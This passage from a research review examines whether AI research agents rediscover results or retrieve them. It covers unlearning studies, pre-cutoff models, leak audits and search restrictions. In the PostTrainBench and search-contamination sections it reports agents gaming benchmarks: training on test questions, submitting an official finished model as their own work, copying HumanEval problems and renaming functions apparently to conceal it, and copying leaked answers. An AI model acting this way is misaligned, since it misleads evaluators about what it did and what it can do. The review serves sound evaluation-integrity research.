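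The model receives the research question, a summary of existing methods, and the titles and abstracts of about 75 candidate papers. It narrows them to 15 and then to three. GPT-4o's final three included 45.65% of the true inspirations, compared with 4% for random choice.

That comparison overstates the model's skill, because two-thirds of the wrong candidates came from other parts of the same discipline or from other disciplines, and GPT-4o almost never kept those to the end. Choosing three at random from only the closely related candidates would find about 11% of the inspirations. GPT-4o still found about four times that share.

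Larger models didn't do much better. Llama 3.1 scored 37.87% with 8 billion parameters and 44.87% with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues attribute 56% of a sample of errors to the models judging papers by surface overlap with the question. All the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

To check for memorisation, Liu and colleagues repeated the test using only papers published after July 2024. GPT-4o scored 45.22%, almost the same as before, but the original papers were already later than its October 2023 knowledge cutoff. The check is more informative for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff was April 2024 and whose score went from 41.62% to 42.41%. Neither comparison completely rules out recall, because journal papers often appear online as preprints months before publication.

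Hindsight is harder to remove, because a model that had read the finished paper wrote the research question, and the question's wording may hint at the solution. A researcher also has to find candidates among millions of papers rather than 75. On INSPIRE, where agents search the literature themselves, the best agent's score was low.

### Comparing models with different knowledge

Another way to study prior knowledge is to keep the task the same and change what the model knows. The simplest method is to compare models with different knowledge cutoffs. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose cutoff is September 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs they used for GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1's knowledge of recent research was part of its advantage, but it is also a much stronger model, and the comparison can't separate the effect of recent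 knowledge from that of greater ability.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training the same models on different data. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result that became public after the model's cutoff.

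The researchers varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Many such facts are a sign that the data cover only part of what is true, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to meet new ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected probability that a model's output is a discovery is at most

*β*(*μ* + *e* + √(3 ln(3/*δ*)/*N*))

Here *μ* is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training documents *N*, *e* measures how badly calibrated the model is, and *β* is the highest chance that any plausible unseen statement is true. The bound holds with probability 1 − *δ*.

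In the experiments, training on more facts seen once did lead to more discoveries, in both fields and in two families of models. The variety of the training data didn't explain the effect. So training can affect a model's ability to discover things even when the training data doesn't include the answer. However, the tasks are much narrower than a research project, and the theory also implies that models that make more discoveries will make more false statements.

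### Removing a result from the model

In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Robert Yang (2025) proposes using unlearning to remove a known result from a model and then asking the model to derive it again. Yang would also remove the result's "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of facts that lead to the result. He would then evaluate the new derivation with a proof checker or hidden tests.

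The paper contains no experiment, and the forget-closure is hard to define. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so someone has to decide which facts count as support. Removing too few lets the model recover the answer easily, while removing too many takes away knowledge that the original discoverers had.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They trained three small open models to stop revealing what they knew about 20 famous algorithms, one at a time. Each model then had to solve programming problems that called for the missing algorithm, within a time limit that slower methods would exceed. It could run code and try again after feedback. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts.

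| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Before unlearning, the Qwen Thinking model and Gemma could solve almost all the problems. After it, there were nine algorithms that no model recovered without hints, including Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices.

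A success doesn't prove that the model reinvented the algorithm, because unlearning may leave traces. Gemma recovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 88.3% of attempts, but all three models' answers to follow-up questions contained more information about that algorithm than about any other. The problem statement also provides a hint. For Dijkstra's algorithm, it specifies how fast a solution should be, which implies that such a solution exists.

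Failures can mislead too, because unlearning can damage other abilities. After Gemma unlearned one data-compression algorithm, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%. But the Qwen Thinking model kept most of its mathematical ability. It never recovered that algorithm without hints but succeeded every time with step-by-step instructions, so missing knowledge explains its failures better than a loss of programming skill does.

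Zhao, Luo and colleagues also left four models' knowledge intact but prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. The models evidently relied on the name to retrieve or organise what they knew.

Renaming things in the problem can have a similar effect. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a language model had to pick which of two scientific explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time when the researchers left the names in and 48% when they replaced them, with chance at 50%. However, accuracy also fell on two episodes invented for the test, from 83% to 25%, so names can help a model even when there is no history to remember. The model still recognised relativity every time even after the renaming, apparently from the formula (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2).

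### Training only on old text

Telling a modern model to forget recent events doesn't work reliably. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning produced convincing period text. Only training a model from scratch on old text was guaranteed to avoid anachronism. The paper's GPT-1914 was trained this way, on books from 1880 to 1914.

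Several such models now exist. One of the largest, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. Its developers avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages because these tools can insert present-day facts.

Language models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are still weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM and tests such models for knowledge of events before their cutoff and for leaked knowledge of later ones. Even the largest could recall only a modest share of the earlier events. On a set of science questions, TypewriterLM did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Later knowledge can also leak in after the main training. For example, GPT-1900's developer taught it to follow instructions using answers written by modern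 models.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed using this approach to test for artificial general intelligence. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala mentions the version now known as the "Einstein Test", in which a system would know only what people knew in 1911 and would have to arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Cheng (2026), writing in Chinese for QbitAI, describes a version from February in which the cutoff is 1901 and the target is Einstein's 1905 papers.

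The 1911 test is still a proposal. The closest attempt is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. According to the Chinese finance site Jinrongjie (2026), he trained GPT-1900 to see whether it could rediscover light quanta and both theories of relativity. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues, without running an experiment, that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions.

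A model trained on old text might fail the 1911 test only because too little text survives from before 1911 to train a capable model. Machine learning would be a better subject, because a model trained only on text from before October 2024 could have nearly everything the NanoGPT speedrunners could read before Muon. A tester could then ask it for a better optimizer. The obstacle is the cost of training a strong model from scratch for each cutoff. Zhao, Luo and colleagues considered retraining without the target algorithms but chose unlearning because retraining would have been prohibitively expensive.

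## Audits of what agents find when the web is open

Nobody can list everything a model remembers, but an agent that searches the web usually leaves a log of its queries and the pages it opened. Auditors can check the log for pages that revealed the answer. This is easiest for quiz questions, whose answers are short and easy to recognise. Research tasks are harder to audit because reusing public material is often part of the task.

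### Copies of the test on a dataset site

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines search-time contamination as an agent retrieving material that gives clues to an answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". The definition covers copies of a test and pages that quote it, but not an original source that happens to contain the answer, so a withheld research paper would fall outside it.

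The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, tested three search agents from Perplexity on three sets of questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by experts in over a hundred fields. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions, which each agent attempted four times. They flagged an attempt if any web address the agent retrieved contained both "huggingface" and a short form of the test's name, such as "hle". The table shows the share of attempts flagged.

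| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

Han and colleagues put this at about 3% of questions, which fits Humanity's Last Exam but is too high for SimpleQA. The official Humanity's Last Exam dataset on Hugging Face had restricted access, but other users had uploaded open copies. In one log, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the answer in one of these copies and submitted the copy's answer.

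On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is about half a point, because few questions were affected. Half a point can still matter near the top of a leaderboard, where OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by 2.2 points.

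The rerun with Hugging Face blocked is better evidence than the first comparison. On GPQA, the first comparison showed no advantage on flagged questions, yet blocking the site lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them. But the block also removed any legitimate material on Hugging Face, and each agent had only about 80 flagged questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

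The leak rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. A low rate on this check therefore doesn't show that those agents avoided leaks elsewhere.

Han and colleagues also compared no search, search limited to pages from before each test's release, and unrestricted search. These conditions correspond roughly to the closed-book, clean-corpus and live-web scores. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, search limited to older pages raised scores well above the closed-book level, and unrestricted search raised them further. Blocking Hugging Face lowered the agents' scores only slightly overall. Some of the remaining gain from unrestricted search may have come from copies and discussions of the test on other sites, which can't be detected by checking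 for one site's address.

### Three kinds of leak

A page about a dataset may not show any answers, and a page on an unrelated site may show them all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a study from June, therefore looked at what the pages said. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

- metadata leakage, when the search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to a site likely to host its questions
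- question-context leakage, when a page repeats the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer
- explicit answer leakage, when a page contains both the question and the correct answer

They detected the first kind by matching addresses against a list of patterns. For the second, they measured how much of the question appeared on the page:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by page and question / length of question

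For the third, they gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro the question, the correct answer and the page. The model could report a leak only if the page contained long verbatim stretches of the question alongside the answer.

When people checked the results, about 95% of the answer leaks reported on MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, were genuine. On part of another test, Medbullets, all the reported leaks were genuine, and the detector had found 83.3% of the leaks that people found. The 83.3% is based on at most a dozen leaks, so the detector's true miss rate could be quite different.

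The main experiment ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on 6,803 questions from six tests, nearly all of them medical. The share of questions with a leaked answer is calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy without web | Accuracy with web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.47% | 87.34% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% | 91.96% | 94.86% |
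| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.15% | 76.17% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.00% | 91.28% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 15.44% | 24.83% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.45% | 40.61% |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and circulate widely on revision sites and forums. That probably explains why its leak rate is much higher than those of the other datasets.

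Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall accuracy (24.83%) and its accuracy on questions with no suspicious address in the search results (20.78%). But the patterns for suspicious addresses included "github.com" and the words "question" and "test", so many harmless pages would have matched.

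The detector found leaked answers for only 3 of the 149 questions. Without those leaks, the agent's score would have fallen by at most about 2 points. For three other questions, the agent saw the context but not the answer, and it got all three wrong. The 4% therefore looks too high as an estimate of what copying contributed, unless the detector missed several leaks.

On MedMCQA, the agent was right on about 95% of the 507 questions with a leaked answer and about 85% of the other 1,582. Web access had raised its overall accuracy by nearly 15 points, and leaving out the leaked questions would lower it by less than 3. If the two groups were about equally hard, most of the gain didn't come from the leaked answers that the detector caught.

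Wang and colleagues also followed the agent's answer from turn to turn. On MedQA, it was right 7.7% of the time just before a leaked answer appeared and 89.7% of the time just after. The jump is partly artificial, because a turn on which the agent gave no answer counted as wrong. To allow for the timing of leaks, they used a method from medical statistics for studying how long patients survive. It models the chance *h*(*t*) that an agent first reaches the right answer at turn *t* as

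*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *β*₃*x*₃)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the chance with no leak so far, and each *x* is 1 if the agent has already met that kind of leak and 0 otherwise. A leak multiplies the chance by exp(*β*), which ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six tests for explicit answers. For metadata, it was below 1 on five of the tests, perhaps because agents got more suspicious search results on questions they found difficult. Seeing the question without its answer didn't consistently help, but it was often a step towards a leak, and on four tests it made the agent 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer later.

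The study also tested three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, compared with 9 for Step Deep Research and none for Valyu. But search as a whole raised Gemini's score only from 97% to 99%, presumably because the model had already learned most of the answers.

Valyu's clean result didn't carry over to another test. Valyu searches curated sources, including PubMed, a database of medical papers. When Wang and colleagues tried it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a set of questions about PubMed abstracts, they found leaks on 65 according to their detailed account and 78 according to the main text. They conclude that the risk depends on how much the material an agent can search overlaps with the material used to build the test. A machine learning task built from a published paper has that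 overlap from the start if the agent can search the literature.

### Training a small model with the web open

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) audited agents doing post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The benchmark gives the agent a base model with up to 4 billion parameters, one H100 chip, ten hours and unrestricted internet access, but no training data or starter code. The agent has to raise the model's score on a given test, such as HumanEval (short programming problems), GPQA or BFCL (using software functions correctly).

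Pairing four base models with seven tests gives 28 tasks. The rules allow a great deal of reuse, but not of the test itself or finished models.

| Material | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Reading them and scoring the model on them | Training on the questions or the answers |
| Other datasets | Training on similar data that doesn't overlap with the test | Training on data that contains test problems |
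| Other models | Downloading them to inspect or run | Fine-tuning them or submitting them as the result |
| Scoring program | Running it | Changing it |

One run by Claude Opus 4.5 is an example of legitimate reuse. The agent searched for Magicoder, a public collection of coding exercises, to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. It wrote a filter to drop any exercise that defined one of more than 70 functions from the test. After one training run timed out, it cut the dataset and tried again. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in nine hours and 20 minutes. An engineer given the same job could have found and used the same exercises, so the run also satisfies CAISI's proposed rule for telling research from leaks.

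The agents varied much less in their methods than in their data. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only Claude agents also used reinforcement learning, and only in some runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents considered the choice of method largely settled and put their effort into data and settings. Open web access therefore seems to have helped mostly by supplying training material, which the agents in OWE-Bench couldn't download.

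The benchmark used another agent, Codex running GPT-5.1 Codex, to check the code from each run for violations. Codex raised 23 contamination flags across five agents in the later part of the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

An overall rate of one flag in seven runs understates the problem on some tests. Opus 4.6 received eight flags on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs, three for each base model. If each flag belongs to a different run, two-thirds of those runs broke the rules.

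Some violations were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 included all 448 GPQA questions in its training data, repeated ten times. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official finished version of the model. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its script and in one case added "_custom" to the function names, which Rank and colleagues describe as an attempt to hide the copying.

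Other cases could have been mistakes. The public copy of BFCL keeps its test questions in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on them. Opus 4.6 used a public coding dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, an overlap that a human engineer might also have missed. The resulting score is invalid whether or not the contamination was deliberate, but an honest mistake with a mislabelled file is much weaker evidence that an agent is willing to cheat.

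A flagged run receives the score of the untrained base model. This removes any points gained by cheating but makes the average harder to interpret, since a low average can result from poor training or from rule violations. Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% on HumanEval, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model tested only once per task, reached 42.4%. The penalties probably account for part of that gap. Reporting the average of the clean runs alongside the violation rate would separate the effect of poor training from the effect of penalties.

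In the March 2026 results of *PostTrainBench*, Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for their developers' finished versions. The later conference version reports a best agent score of 27.9%. Both figures predate the models in the OWE-Bench experiments, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Traces left by earlier runs

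Agents can also contaminate the web for later agents. In a blog post on BrowseComp, the set of hard search questions, Anthropic described commercial websites that automatically create a permanent page for each search. When an agent searches such a site for part of a BrowseComp question, its wording stays in the page's address, where later agents can find it. One agent worked out that other agents had searched for the same puzzle.

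Even when these pages don't contain the answer, they may show how an earlier agent divided up the problem or what it suspected, which could lead a later agent to the right answer or to the same wrong guess. They also accumulate with every evaluation, so a model tested this year may find more of them than one tested last year. The comparison would then be slightly unfair even if neither model found a copy of the test.

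Anthropic's corrections give some idea of how much leaks of all kinds affected the score. In the changelog of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved detector flagged 11 answers from a team of agents as unintended solutions. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.87 points instead of 0.24, so a penalty like PostTrainBench's would have greatly overstated the effect of the leaks.

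Han and colleagues warn that publishing an agent's search logs can spread test data beyond its original source, although they released their own logs so that others could check the results. For a research task, a log may contain a working solution, and an agent that finds it can skip most of the work.

### Hints that an audit can miss

An audit catches copied answers much more easily than a decisive hint. For example, an agent asked to speed up the NanoGPT run as it stood just before Muon might read a blog post saying that training goes faster if all the directions in an update are about equally large, then write and tune an optimizer on that principle. The post may have supplied the hardest part of the solution, even if it never mentions the speedrun and the agent copied no code. But the post's URL might match none of Wang and colleagues' patterns, its overlap with the task description would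 be close to zero, and the answer detector would pass it because it doesn't repeat the task.

This is partly deliberate. Wang and colleagues told their detector to accept pages that help an agent deduce an answer. That makes sense for a medical exam, where consulting a guideline is legitimate, but in a research task such a page could contain the discovery being withheld.

PostTrainBench ran into this difficulty even with fairly clear rules. Its instructions to the judge allow agents to read the test questions. Opus 4.6 studied the BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures, and Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's grading criteria and wrote data to match. Rank and colleagues count both cases as contamination, though neither agent had to copy a question. The judge works from the run's code, where such data can look like any other training set an agent wrote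 itself, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations or raise false alarms.

Audits can also overstate a leak's effect by treating a page that the agent opened as a page that it needed. Gemini's results on MedQA and Anthropic's rerun both suggest that this happens often. Removing the leak and repeating the run is a better test, but on a ten-hour training task the evaluator would need several repeats to separate the leak's effect from chance.

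The low leak rates on question sets are also a poor guide to tasks built from published papers. Quiz answers usually leak because somebody has posted the questions where an agent's search tool can read them. In a task built from a paper, the withheld method was public before the benchmark existed, so a capable agent searching for good methods is likely to find it. Valyu's results on PubMedQA are a closer comparison than the 3% on Humanity's Last Exam.

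Auditors of such tasks know the source paper, so they can search the logs for its title, its authors and the address of its code. Such a search would show, for example, how many of the extra proofs on ResearchProofBench came after a visit to the original paper. It would miss a later paper that describes the same method under another name, and an auditor would need to know the field well to recognise one.

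## Web access limited by blocked sites, dates or stored copies

An audit finds a leak only after it has happened, so a designer can also try to prevent leaks by limiting what the agent may read, ideally without blocking material a researcher would legitimately use. Three ways to do this are blocklists, date filters and frozen snapshots.

### Blocking the authors' code

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. The agent receives each paper and writes the code for its experiments from scratch. A language model then grades the work against detailed criteria that the designers wrote with one of the paper's authors.

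The agent may browse the web but may not use anything from the sites on the blocklist for the paper it is replicating, which contains the authors' own repository and any other replications online. It can still use other papers, documentation and software packages. Blocking is fairly easy here because the agent already has the paper and only the code is off limits. ResearchGym's blocklist must also cover the method, which can appear in many more places.

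PaperBench told agents not to use the listed sites but did not block access to them. To catch breaches, the designers searched each run's log for the listed addresses and had a person read the surrounding lines, since an address can appear in a log without the agent having used it. They found 10 breaches in 646 runs, about 1.5%, and scored those runs zero.

The penalties lowered the overall average by only about 0.3 points, assuming the ten penalized runs would otherwise have scored 21%, the average of the best agent in the main experiment. The effect on a single task can be much larger. GPT-4o's three attempts at a paper on shrinking language models counted as 0%, 2.7% and 19.3%. The zero was a penalty, and it cut the average for that paper from 11.0% to 7.3%.

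The true breach rate may be higher than 1.5%, because a search for known addresses misses copies of the code held elsewhere. Most of the agents also gave up early, so they had few occasions to look for code. A more persistent agent would search more and probably find code more often.

A blocklist also doesn't stop a model from using code it memorized in training. Starace and colleagues note that the original code for almost all of the papers is online. They thought models from early 2025 were unlikely to have learned it, but warned that future models might.

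### Searching papers up to a date

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 2,400 problems in 11 tests of scientific work. Its designers, at the Allen Institute for AI, built search tools that run on a large collection of papers instead of the open web. An agent can search by topic or title, look for passages, fetch a paper, list the papers that cite it, or look up an author's other work. In most of the literature tests, the tools return only papers from before a set date, which is 17 October 2024 for the biology questions and either 1 May or 1 June 2025 for the computer science ones.

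These dates reflect when the designers created the tests. The filter therefore gives agents tested in different years much the same literature, and it keeps out later papers that might discuss the tests. It does not hide the answers, because agents are supposed to find the right paper. A benchmark that withholds a method needs a separate cutoff date for each task, earlier than the source paper's publication, as with PACE's dated abstracts.

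The literature tests measure only how well agents use papers. Agents find papers that match a description, answer biology questions, write long answers with citations, and fill in tables that compare several papers. In the full research tasks, an agent starts with an idea, runs experiments, and produces a written report with code. The table shows average scores for agents from 2025. ReAct and Smolagents are general-purpose programs for running an agent, while Asta v0 combines several specialised agents.

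| Agent | Literature tests | Full research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asta v0, several models | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| ReAct, GPT-5 | 54.6 | 36.1 |
| ReAct, o3 | 46.8 | 28.0 |
| Smolagents, GPT-5 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Smolagents, Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| ReAct, GPT-5 mini | 36.5 | 12.6 |
| ReAct, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36.2 | 4.6 |
| Smolagents, Llama 4 Scout | 20.0 | 0.5 |

The two columns use different scales, so Asta v0's scores of 62.2 for reading and 68.8 for full research tasks can't be compared directly. The research score is roughly the average share of required steps that an agent completed. No agent completed every step in more than about 5% of the projects.

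Agents that did well on literature tended to do well on research, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across the eight agents. But much of that correlation comes from the best agent and the three weakest, which rank the same on both. Among the other four, the two that ran on ReAct were ahead on literature, and the two that ran on Smolagents were ahead on research. GPT-5 appears in both pairs, so the program around a model can matter as much as the model. This reversal is uncertain for GPT-5, because it comes from the easier of two sets of research tasks, and ReAct was ahead on the harder set.

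AstaBench supplies its paper search only for the literature tests. The standard tool for the full research tasks is a notebook for running code, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how much reading contributes to research.

### Replacing the web with a fixed set of documents

*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, replaces live search with 100,195 stored documents. OpenAI's o3 received each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions with its answer and searched for pages that supported every clue. It failed to find them for 124 questions, and the designers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for anything missing, after which 830 questions remained.

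A set containing only useful pages would have made the search trivial, so the designers used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them. The average question has about six supporting documents and 76 distracting ones.

Because the documents never change, a tester can swap the search tool but keep the agent, or the reverse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models tested, all from 2025. BM25 is a long-established method that matches keywords. Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a language model to match texts by meaning.

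| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

The better search tool more than doubled the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. When given all the supporting documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures came from not getting the evidence. This was partly because each search result showed only the beginning of a document. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. If a benchmark reported only a final score, these search failures would look like failures of the model.

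The fixed set of documents can't stop a model from answering from its training. In the first column, GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the questions without any documents, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp.

The designers also knew the answers when they chose the documents, and they dropped every question whose evidence they couldn't assemble. This may have made searching easier than on the real web. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search, about ten points lower than with the fixed set and the better search tool.

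Choosing the documents is harder still for a research task. A small library built around the published solution would steer the agent towards that solution, while one built without it in mind might lack what a different approach needs. A much broader copy of the web, like OWE-Bench's, reduces this problem but is too large to check page by page.

### Pages that change after their date

A date filter works only if a page's date matches its contents. The best evidence on this comes from forecasting, where researchers have long tested models on past events. In such a backtest, a model in 2026 might have to predict a 2025 event using only material from before it. The outcome is withheld from the model, just as the method is in a research task.

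El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions. They collected around 100 pages per question and used a language model to check each page for information from after the cutoff date. About a third of the pages contained such information. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. An agent that opens only a few pages would see fewer leaks, but one that keeps searching might see most of them.

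Many leaks came from pages that their owners kept updating. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database that went online in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. The NanoGPT speedrun's documentation also grew with each record, so a filter that relied on the page's original date could let an agent read about Muon when it was supposed to be working before Muon existed.

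Other leaks came from later material that appeared alongside the old text. A 2016 article on the missile question leaked nothing itself, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page about an old machine learning method could likewise link to the newer method that replaced it. Omissions can also reveal an answer. One page's timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

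Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured the problem more directly. They recorded what several search services returned while questions were still open, then repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with date filters on. Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from both sets of results. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

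| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The filtered results from Tavily and Exa made Gemini look better than the prediction markets, which scored 0.176 on the larger set that Gemini's questions came from. The 10% in the first row comes mostly from facts that were already public and mistakes by the model that judged the pages.

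One reason for the leaks is that only 36.8% of the documents Tao and colleagues recorded had a date. Exa's filter removed results whose dates were too recent but let undated ones through. Removing every undated page would be safer but would also remove most of the web. Research papers usually have reliable dates, so a filter on a paper archive should leak less than one on the whole web, provided it checks the date of each version and not just the first.

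### How much the leaks are worth

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the three-score comparison of closed-book, clean-corpus and live-web results. Four models answered 300 questions about past events under three conditions: no search, search with a date filter, and the same filtered search with a second model removing any result that seemed to contain later information. The second model was given neither the question nor the answer, so it couldn't favour pages that supported the correct answer.

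GLM-5 scored 45.5 without search, 56.1 with both filters and 72.5 with the date filter alone. Legitimate reading therefore added about 11 points, and using the date filter alone added another 16. The other three models gained 17 to 19 points from legitimate reading and another 13 to 15 with the date filter alone. A benchmark that used only a date filter would have greatly overstated all four models' skill at reading.

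Only part of the second gain comes from leakage, because the stricter filter also removed some harmless results, such as published schedules of future events. It kept only about 40% of the search results. In a separate check, 1.37% of the results that passed both filters still contained later facts. If leaks were spread evenly, an agent that saw eight results would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

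A research benchmark could copy this design, but the second filtering step would be harder. A model can easily detect a football score from after the cutoff, but detecting that an undated blog post describes a method still unpublished at the cutoff would require knowledge of the field's history.

### Search rankings shaped by later events

Even if every page predates the cutoff, the order of the search results can reveal later events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. An article on how the Electoral College works appeared near the top, although few people connected that date with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that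 such examples can't prove that later events changed the ranking.

Stronger evidence comes from OWE-Bench, whose snapshot is slightly biased towards papers and packages that later became prominent. Cole and colleagues measured this bias with matched pairs and found a similar amount in live search. Even a small bias could matter in research, where deciding what to read is part of the work. If Muon's later success put the 1933 paper on which its iteration is based at the top of a search about optimizers, the ranking would give the agent a large hint, even though the paper is more than 90 years old.

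Storing pages in advance doesn't keep out later information if a live search engine ranks them. *Bench to the Future*, a 2025 forecasting benchmark, stored pages before the outcomes were known but used live Google search to order them. The paper acknowledges that this could let later events influence the results.

The alternative is to rank old pages using only old information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) builds an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026 and ranks them with BM25, using word counts from those pages alone. A repeated search then returns the same results, and later events can't affect their order.

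Keyword search provides this protection but is weaker than a modern search model. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 14 points lower with BM25 than with the modern search model. A search model trained before the cutoff might recover some of that loss, but the designer would need a different one for each cutoff date.

### Models that already know the answer

None of these designs changes what the model learned in training. If the model's knowledge cutoff is later than the filter date, it may know about work that is too recent to appear in its searches.

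The source paper for ResearchGym's task on replaying past experiences, for example, appeared on 23 October 2024. Suppose a designer sets the filter to 22 October 2024 and tests two models whose cutoffs Paleka and colleagues report. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and the Claude model on Anthropic's chat site in early 2025 had a stated cutoff of November 2024. The last row of the table uses ResearchGym's actual filter date but omits its blocklist.

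| Filter date | GPT-4o, cutoff October 2023 | Claude, cutoff November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Can't remember the paper or find it | Can't find the paper but may remember it |
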